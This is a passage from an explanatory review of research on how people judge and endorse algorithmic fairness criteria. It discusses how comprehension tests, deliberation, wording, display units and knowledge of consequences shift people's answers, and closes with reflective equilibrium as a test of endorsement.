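Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short comprehension tests into such programs and suggest giving more weight to people who pass. This would make the answers more trustworthy but less representative. Sasaki and colleagues, for example, excluded 62 percent of their respondents, including 76 percent of those in France. If education predicts who passes, relying on a test also reduces the influence of less educated people, whom Saha and colleagues expect biased systems to harm most. Researchers can instead use a test to decide who needs more explanation, and let people choose once they have understood. Kandul and colleagues similarly made everyone calculate the rates correctly, but only after participants had chosen a criterion.

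### Explaining, choosing and negotiating

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, gave people much more time to learn. EARN stands for "explain, ask, review, negotiate". Eighteen people without a background in AI each had an hour-long session with a program that showed how a credit-rating model had treated 200 applicants. The program covered eight fairness criteria. For each one, participants could read a plain definition, see the model's result, check how individual applicants were counted, and change a prediction to see how the results changed.

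They then ranked their three favourite criteria. Nobody put demographic parity first, and false negative rate parity and equalised odds got one first place each. Seven people preferred conditional statistical parity, which requires equal shares of positive predictions among people who are alike in a relevant respect, such as job or savings. Six put counterfactual fairness first, and five chose consistency, which measures whether similar applicants get the same prediction. (Two people ranked these last two criteria equally.) A single choice from a list can't express one participant's view, which depended on the base rate. This person wanted false negative rate parity if most applicants had good credit, false positive rate parity if most had bad credit, and both if the numbers were equal.

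Luo and colleagues also asked how large a gap between groups people would tolerate. Answers ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points and averaged about 9. Tolerance matters because criteria that can't all hold exactly can often all hold approximately, as Bell and colleagues showed.

The researchers next formed three teams, separating people with similar preferences, and asked each team to agree unanimously on a result. The first team mostly voted and settled on conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a second check if someone complained. In the second team, everyone explained their preferences and nobody changed their mind, so they compromised by combining conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness and consistency. The third team debated, with two members leading the opposing sides, and put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity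 second.

Discussion brought out reasons that participants hadn't considered on their own. One realised only in the team session how hard it would be to explain to others which applicants count as similar. But all three teams kept both kinds of fairness, and they didn't have to show that any model could satisfy the combination. If a developer found that no model could, they would know which criterion the team ranked first, but not how much of the other to sacrifice.

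Luo and colleagues also did not test how well the participants understood what they were negotiating about, and eight of the 18 found the program mentally demanding. Verheyden and colleagues warn that a confident person who misunderstands a metric, for example by reading a fairness score the wrong way round, could steer a group towards the wrong conclusion. Deliberation therefore cannot replace a comprehension test, which participants need to take before they start.

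### What the list leaves out

In *I think this is fair*, a later study by the same researchers, participants chose which characteristics of loan applicants mattered and matched each one with a fairness criterion. Some preferred to design their own criterion instead of using one from the list. Four of the 30 people recruited did not fit the exercise because they judged fairness by which information the model used and not by its results, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis. In a questionnaire with a fixed list, all four would probably have been counted as supporting one of the listed criteria.

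Japanese respondents in the four-country survey often chose the option to adopt a different rule for the art prize. Sasaki and colleagues think these respondents objected to considering the pupils' parents at all. If so, a survey that made them choose one of the four rules would have recorded support for a comparison they rejected.

Asking people to choose from a list of fairness criteria also assumes that they want some form of equality between groups. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) asked people about both performance and fairness metrics for a job-matching system. The two largest clusters, which together held 89 percent of participants, showed interest only in performance. One cared about precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and the other about specificity, the share of people without the outcome whom the system correctly rules out.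 Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups, and false positive rate parity requires equal specificity. If offered only parity criteria, the first cluster might have chosen predictive parity and the second false positive rate parity, without either caring whether the groups were equal.

Adding "none of these" to a list takes almost no effort and would identify some of these people. Letting respondents write their own criterion is harder. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* notes that people without AI expertise seem to find this difficult. In the loan study, sessions lasted nearly two hours, and a researcher was present to ask what each definition meant.

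### Agreeing with a phrase

When people are asked to choose a criterion directly, they can endorse its wording without accepting what it requires. For example, "Equal Probability for Qualified Candidates" will appeal to anyone who believes that qualifications should count, including people who just want the best applicants hired and don't care about group rates. This is the opposite of the error that affects small sets of decisions, where people's answers can conform to a criterion they don't endorse.

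Suppose 40 qualified men and 10 qualified women apply for 20 jobs, and the 20 strongest applicants are 12 men and 8 women. Someone who wants the best applicants hired will accept these 20, although the company would then hire 30 percent of the qualified men and 80 percent of the qualified women. If the company hires only qualified people, false negative rate parity requires it to hire 16 men and 4 women, so four of the eight women would lose their places to weaker men. A respondent who chose the rule for its name may well object to that result. A supporter of demographic parity might object to either result, depending on how many unqualified people applied.

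People may not work out such consequences for themselves. In *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?* (Haider, Clifton and Yin, 2024), 213 people compared models that satisfied different criteria. The models decided who needed intensive care, who could use a medical device, or which rent payments were fraudulent. Participants recognised that different mistakes were worse in different settings, but they did not tend to prefer the criterion that equalised the worse mistake. They may have had other reasons for their choices, or they may not have connected each criterion with the mistakes it equalises. Their choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a follow-up question about a worked example might.

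Such a follow-up also asks for judgments of particular decisions, but they are more useful here because the researcher already knows which criterion the respondent chose and can pick the example in which it is hardest to accept. If the respondent still accepts it, that is good evidence that he endorses it. If he rejects the result, his first answer was not a settled view, and the researcher has to ask whether he would give up the criterion or accept the result after all.

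## How display, wording and knowledge of consequences change the answer

Participants seemed to favour demographic parity in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, which showed them individual decisions, but leaned towards equal false positive rates in Harrison and colleagues' experiment, which showed them group rates. The difference in display may explain the disagreement, but the studies also differed in several other ways.

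| | Srivastava and colleagues | Harrison and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Display | Ten people, with race, gender, outcome and both predictions | Bar graphs of each group's rates |
| Question | Which algorithm is "more discriminatory" | How biased and how fair each model is, then which of the two they favour |
| Criteria compared | Demographic parity, accuracy parity, predictive parity, false negative rate parity | Demographic parity, accuracy parity, false positive rate parity, ignoring race |
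| Overall accuracy | The same for both algorithms | Often different |
| Comparisons per person | Up to 20 | One |
| Inference | A response model matches the answers to a criterion | A count of stated preferences |

The results conflict less directly than they seem to, because Srivastava and colleagues never included demographic parity and false positive rate parity as candidates in the same run. The two studies' main experiments share only demographic parity and accuracy parity, but their results for those criteria also disagree. Demographic parity fitted most of Srivastava and colleagues' participants and accuracy parity almost none, whereas Harrison and colleagues' participants showed no significant preference between the two. Harrison and colleagues' groups were small, so their study could have missed a modest preference, but hardly one that lopsided.

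The choice of candidate criteria can't explain the difference between the studies, since both criteria were available in both. The failure to match the models' accuracy can't explain it either, because Harrison and colleagues' model with equal outcomes had the higher average accuracy of the pair, which should have increased support for demographic parity. The subject probably doesn't explain it, since both studies asked about criminal justice, although one scenario concerned bail and the other mainly sentencing.

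The remaining explanations are the display, the question and the method of inference, which are harder to separate. Srivastava and colleagues' version with menus doesn't isolate the effect of the display, because it showed group statistics alongside the ten individuals. Neither study varied the wording of its comparison. The word "discriminatory" may lead people to look for unequal treatment of groups, while "fair" may also make them think of defendants jailed by mistake. The method of inference matters because a response model can classify people as endorsing demographic parity when they compared predictions without looking at outcomes.

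Researchers could separate these explanations by using the same pairs of algorithms throughout. Some participants would see individuals and others would see rates. Half of each group would say which algorithm was more discriminatory, and the other half would say which was fairer. Srivastava and colleagues warned that a different set-up might lead to different conclusions.

### Text, graphs and hidden outcomes

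Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of the display in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*. They asked 80 American online workers which facts about people an algorithm should use. Each worker made five assessments for an algorithm that predicts reoffending and five for one that predicts loan repayment. The facts included age, prior convictions and loan size, along with irrelevant ones such as height. Half the workers read short text summaries of the data and half saw scatterplots. Within each half, some saw the data split by what people later did, and others saw everyone together.

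Van Berkel and colleagues excluded five people who had misunderstood the introduction. They report that the rest were more likely to include a fact when they read about it than when they saw a scatterplot. But the effect depended on the fact. In the lending scenario, their fitted model implies that text cut the odds of including age by more than half but roughly doubled the odds of including the size of the loan. Showing the true outcomes roughly halved the odds of including age in the reoffending scenario and made little difference in the lending scenario.

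Fewer than 20 people saw each combination of format and outcomes, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Some of the effects may come from people misreading the graphs. Those who saw scatterplots split by outcome were especially likely to complain that the graphs were hard to interpret, and one wasn't sure of "reading the graphs entirely correctly". The questions also concerned an algorithm's inputs, so nobody expressed a view on group rates. Still, the experiment shows that seeing true outcomes can change people's judgments of a prediction tool in one setting but not in another, so it is risky to assume that everyone who can see the outcomes uses them.

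Wording had weaker effects in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021), an experiment with 747 American online workers. Each participant chose ten times between two hypothetical people who differed at random in age, race, criminal history, health, occupation, children, upbringing and political party. The service was housing, college tuition, a life-saving COVID treatment or device, or relief from mild COVID discomfort. Some participants decided who should get the service and others who should lose it. Some questions asked which choice was "most fair", while others asked whom the participant would choose.

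Hannan and colleagues tested whether each change of wording altered the pattern of choices for each service. Three of the eight tests were significant at the usual threshold, all for the two lower-stakes services. Mentioning fairness changed choices about tuition (p = 0.03). Asking who should lose the service, rather than who should get it, changed choices about tuition (p < 0.001) and pain relief (p = 0.03). Only the result with p < 0.001 would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests.

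The service mattered more than the wording. Participants favoured 70-year-olds for housing and pain relief, but disfavoured them for tuition and life-saving treatment. The weaker effect of wording suggests that "fair" and "should get" mean much the same to people when the stakes are high. It doesn't show whether "fair" and "discriminatory" also mean much the same. Participants were comparing two people, so wording might matter more in a question about groups.

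### Equal in which unit?

Changing the unit in which people see an outcome has much larger effects. Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2022), in *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*, told participants about two Dutch companies that had underpaid their taxes. Company A made €1,500 a day and company B made €1,000. Some participants read that the government had fined A €75,000 and B €55,000. Others read the same fines expressed as 50 days' profit for A and 55 days' profit for B. On a scale from −50 (extremely unfair to A) to +50 (extremely unfair to B), the average rating was −4.9 for the fines in euros and 17.4 for the fines in days. The difference was 1.21 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

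Evers and colleagues repeated the test with points that had no meaning outside the experiment, to rule out the possibility that participants had assumed the government had a good reason for choosing euros or days. Brian earned $0.50 per point and Max earned $1. Participants judged a bonus of 25 points for Brian and 15 for Max to be unfair to Max when it was stated in points, but unfair to Brian when it was stated in dollars ($12.50 for Brian and $15 for Max).

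Confusion about converting between the units explains part of the effect. In a further experiment with 813 people, the two descriptions of the bonus produced ratings 21 points apart. The gap fell to 7.8 points when each description also gave the bonus in the other unit, so that only the order of the units differed.

The effect also appeared when people made decisions themselves. Participants who learned one company had to pay €75,000 fined the other about €58,600 on average. Those who learned it had to pay 50 days' profit set a fine worth about €45,500. After seeing both fines in both units, the two groups revised their answers to about €55,300 and €48,000 respectively. Most participants (61 percent) said such fines should take profit into account, which favours setting them in days' profit, but even these people set different fines depending on the unit.

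People still divided a bonus differently in points than in dollars when real money was at stake. Evers and colleagues had 200 pairs of people play a throwing game on a university campus, then asked the player with the lower rate of pay to divide a bonus. Players who divided dollars kept 57 percent of the money, and players who divided points kept 37 percent. When players could see the conversion, the figures were 56 percent for dollars and 42 percent for points. One player who split the points equally realised he was giving himself too little money, but said "it just feels so wrong to not split the bonus evenly".

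Group fairness criteria raise the same question, because each one expresses mistakes in a different unit. In the example with 100 defendants in each group, the original tool wrongly flags 16 people in A and 8 in B. These mistakes look equal when expressed per 100 flags (25 in each group) but very unequal when expressed per 100 harmless people (40 in A and 11 in B). If people tend to equalise whichever figure they notice first, their answers will support predictive parity when a questionnaire reports mistakes per 100 flags, and false positive rate parity when it reports them per 100 harmless people.

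This could also explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. When people look at ten individuals, the number of flags in each group is the easiest thing to compare. On a bar graph, the share of defendants "mistakenly denied bail" is just as easy to see as the share who get bail. Demographic parity lost its lead once other rates were equally visible, which fits this explanation. But the explanation doesn't account for the modest preference for equal false positive rates, because both of Harrison and colleagues' models had a visible gap.

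Evers and colleagues' experiments are only partly comparable because their points were arbitrary, whereas the choice between flagged people and harmless people as the unit matters morally. A judge and an innocent defendant have reason to care about different rates, so someone who changes their answer when the unit changes may have noticed a second legitimate concern. Researchers could check this by giving everyone both figures and varying only the order. Any remaining difference would be unrelated to the reasons for either criterion.

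### Learning what a principle costs

People also change their minds when they learn what a principle would do. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers studied the principle that an algorithm should ignore race and gender. In July 2020, they surveyed 1,009 Americans, representative of the country by sex, age and ethnicity, about tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Half considered a tool that ignored race and one that used it, and the other half considered the same choice for gender.

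Without further information, 90 percent of respondents preferred the race-blind tool (76 percent of all respondents "strongly"), and 65 percent preferred the gender-blind tool. Many described the use of race as immoral. Other respondents first read a short summary of experts' arguments against blindness. In the version about race, they read that police often arrest Black men for minor violations that they overlook in white men, so three prior arrests may indicate less risk in a Black man than in a white man. A race-blind tool would therefore overestimate the risk that Black defendants pose. In the version about gender, they read that women are less likely than men to commit violent crimes after release.

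After reading the summary, respondents were on average close to indifferent between the tools. Answers shifted similarly among 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers, so professional knowledge didn't keep people from changing their first answers.

A third group saw figures instead of an argument. The race-blind tool always released 50 of every 100 Black defendants and 50 of every 100 white defendants. Depending on the version, the race-specific tool released 30, 45, 50, 55 or 70 of every 100 Black defendants, and enough white defendants to bring the total released to 100. Support for the race-specific tool rose with the number of Black defendants it released. When it released fewer Black defendants than the race-blind tool did, respondents answered much like those who had no information. Nyarko and colleagues infer that people object to the use of race partly because they expect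 it to hurt Black defendants.

None of these figures changed people's preferences as much as the experts' arguments did. Nyarko and colleagues suggest that people found the examples in the summary easier to relate to. The race-blind tool also achieved demographic parity in every version, while the race-specific tool did so in only one, which may have given anyone who wanted equal release rates a reason to keep preferring the race-blind tool. But at least some respondents must have cared about something other than demographic parity, because respondents liked the race-specific tool better when it released 70 Black and 30 white defendants than when it released 50 of each.

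Besides informing people of a consequence, the summary presented one side of a debate, attributed it to experts, and described race-blind tools as discriminatory. Respondents who came to favour the race-specific tool mostly wrote that it would predict more accurately, and only two clearly mentioned higher release rates for Black defendants. They may have learned that ignoring race reduces accuracy, or simply deferred to the experts. A summary of the opposing arguments, for example that officials could abuse racial data, might have led them to favour the race-blind tool again.

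Nyarko and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which 100 online workers judged whether it was fair for a tool to use race or gender, first with no stated benefit and then after reading that it would make the predictions more accurate. The share who thought it fair rose from 21 to 42 percent for race and from 26 to 55 percent for gender. The added clause contained no expert opinion, but respondents may still have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers had in mind.

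### Using group statistics and condemning others for it

People can also reject a principle in words while following it in their own judgments. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) described a man and a woman who had each performed surgery. The man is statistically somewhat more likely to be a doctor, because most doctors are men and nurses perform some minor surgery. Of 199 participants, 93 percent said the two were equally likely to be doctors. They then gave someone who said the man was more likely an average rating of 2.3 out of 7 for being fair, just, accurate and intelligent.

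In another study, participants had 30 cents and could give any of it to such a person. They gave 4 cents on average, compared with 10 cents for someone who called the man and the woman equally likely. But participants were close to neutral about someone who made the same kind of statement about butchers, firefighters or construction workers.

Cao and colleagues then gave 348 people both tasks. Participants first estimated the chance that a person who had spoken to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot. Some were asked about a man and others about a woman. Estimates averaged 90 percent for the man and 68 percent for the woman, close to what the rules of probability implied given the participants' own assumptions. After some unrelated questions, 79 percent of the same people said that a man and a woman who had performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. They also rated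 the person who disagreed below the midpoint of the scale. Even among that person's harshest critics, pilot estimates were about ten points higher for the man than for the woman.

Cao and colleagues found the same pattern when they swapped the occupations, which suggests that it doesn't come from people thinking differently about pilots and doctors. They offer a more charitable explanation for the criticism, which is that participants may have been using statistics about the speaker too, since someone who announces that a man is more likely to be a doctor is more often a sexist than a careful statistician. This would explain the low ratings, but not why most participants also said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors.

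Neither the estimates nor the later answers are enough on their own to show whether these people accept the use of group statistics in judging individuals, although the estimates suggest that they do and the later answers that they don't. People can estimate a probability without approving of a decision based on it, as when they believe that base rates differ but think a court should ignore them. Researchers therefore have to ask separately what people think an institution may do with such beliefs.

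### Asking the same people at two levels

Few studies have asked the same people about fairness both in particular cases and in general terms. Hannan and colleagues did this for the attributes of individuals. After the ten choices, participants rated how important each of the eight attributes had been to them. The ranking of attributes by stated importance correlated with their ranking by actual influence on choices at 0.76 among Democrats and 0.55 among Republicans, though the Republican correlation was not significant. Hannan and colleagues conclude that Democrats were better at identifying what they had relied on, but with only eight attributes, the difference between the correlations is weak evidence for that.

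Health was the main exception. Participants said they relied on it more than their choices indicate, particularly when the service was life-saving. Race had little influence on their choices, and they also rated it as unimportant, but they relied heavily on criminal history. Hannan and colleagues point out that a model built on these preferences would still disadvantage Black people because of existing inequality in criminal justice. Participants never saw the group rates that their choices would produce, so the study doesn't show whether they would have accepted them.

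*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) comes closer than any other study to comparing case judgments with opinions on group criteria. Its participants compared pairs of cases and answered questions about demographic parity and equalised odds, but they understood those questions in two ways. Some thought they were being asked whether satisfying the criterion is enough to make an algorithm fair. Others thought they were being asked whether someone should force the algorithm to satisfy the criterion, which they thought would not necessarily produce a fair result. A person could reasonably say yes to one question and no to the other.

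The questions about pairs had a similar problem. Some participants called the algorithm unfair because it seemed to have made a mistake about one of the two people, not because they had compared the two. Someone whose answers at the two levels disagree may not be inconsistent, since the questions may have been about different things. Researchers need to ask how participants understood each question before treating a mismatch as a conflict between principle and case.

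Outside research on prediction tools, *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020) asked 51 people what fairness meant to them in general and in scheduling work shifts. Equality was the most common answer to both questions, ahead of need. Both questions were abstract, though, so this agreement is weak evidence about concrete cases. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites research in which people preferred different principles for distributing goods in concrete examples than in the abstract.

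### When a changed answer counts as endorsement

If people's answers change this easily, a researcher has to decide which answer to believe. The first answer may depend on the unit used or on a fact the person didn't have, so there is no special reason to trust it, but the last answer isn't more reliable just because it came later.

The philosopher John Rawls described a way to approach this problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with the judgments about particular cases in which she has most confidence, made calmly and without a personal stake, and with principles that seem to explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may revise the principle because it requires something she cannot accept, or change the judgment because she finds no reason to treat that case differently from others. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium, in which her principles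 and judgments fit together and she understands why. In the more demanding version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

Suppose a respondent endorses predictive parity and chooses the original tool from the example, whose flags are right 75 percent of the time in both groups. The researcher points out that it wrongly flags 40 percent of harmless people in A and 11 percent in B, and she finds this unacceptable. She also rejects the tool with equal error rates after learning that it wrongly flags 20 more people in B and helps nobody in A. She then proposes that flags should be equally reliable in both groups and that the false positive rates should differ by no more than ten percentage points. The tool that flags 32 people in each group meets this standard, but it misses 60 percent of the reoffenders in A. If she accepts those misses, her principle and her verdicts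 agree.

This result required both kinds of evidence. Her first answer alone would have classified her as supporting predictive parity without limits, and her objections to particular tools could have fitted several criteria. The process also shows how much she is willing to give up, which a choice from a list does not.

Nyarko and colleagues' respondents had a reason to reconsider when they learned that race-blind tools may misjudge Black defendants, and a view they reached after hearing both sides would be better evidence of endorsement than their first reaction. Reading about points before dollars gave Evers and colleagues' participants no comparable reason to rate a bonus differently. For a designer's purposes, a person endorses a criterion if she keeps it after learning its consequences and seeing them in other units. If she gives it up after learning something relevant, the researcher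 has learned what she cares about more. If she switches back and forth with the wording, she may have no settled view.

However, the result may depend on where the process starts. If the researcher had begun with the share of reoffenders that each tool misses, the respondent might have immediately ruled out the tool with equal flagging and accepted the original tool as the lesser evil. The respondent might stick with either conclusion. In Evers and colleagues' experiments, the first unit that people saw still affected their ratings after they had seen both. Kuhn and Osaki's respondents likewise judged discrimination differently depending on whether they had first read about a Black or a white victim.

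Whoever guides the respondents can also influence the result by choosing the cases, explaining the criteria and deciding when to stop. In the Zurich study of job coaching, the layout of the guiding questions may have steered people towards one criterion. A researcher who believes in equal error rates could keep presenting harmless defendants whom the tool flagged, while one who believes in predictive parity could keep presenting unreliable flags. In either case, respondents might feel that they had thought the matter through for themselves.

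Researchers can measure these influences even if they can't eliminate them. They could randomise the order of cases and principles, assign respondents to guides who favour different criteria, and ask everyone again a few weeks later. If people give roughly the same answers regardless, the order and the guide matter little. Otherwise, the researchers should report the range of results, because choosing one would present the guide's opinion as the public's.

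Philosophers have also objected that reflective equilibrium can make prejudice coherent without making it right. This is a serious problem for using the method to discover what justice requires, but less serious for finding out what people endorse, since people can endorse a mistaken view. A greater difficulty here is that most of the public will never go through the process, so a court that adopted the resulting criterion could say that people accepted it after reflection, but not that the public already held it.
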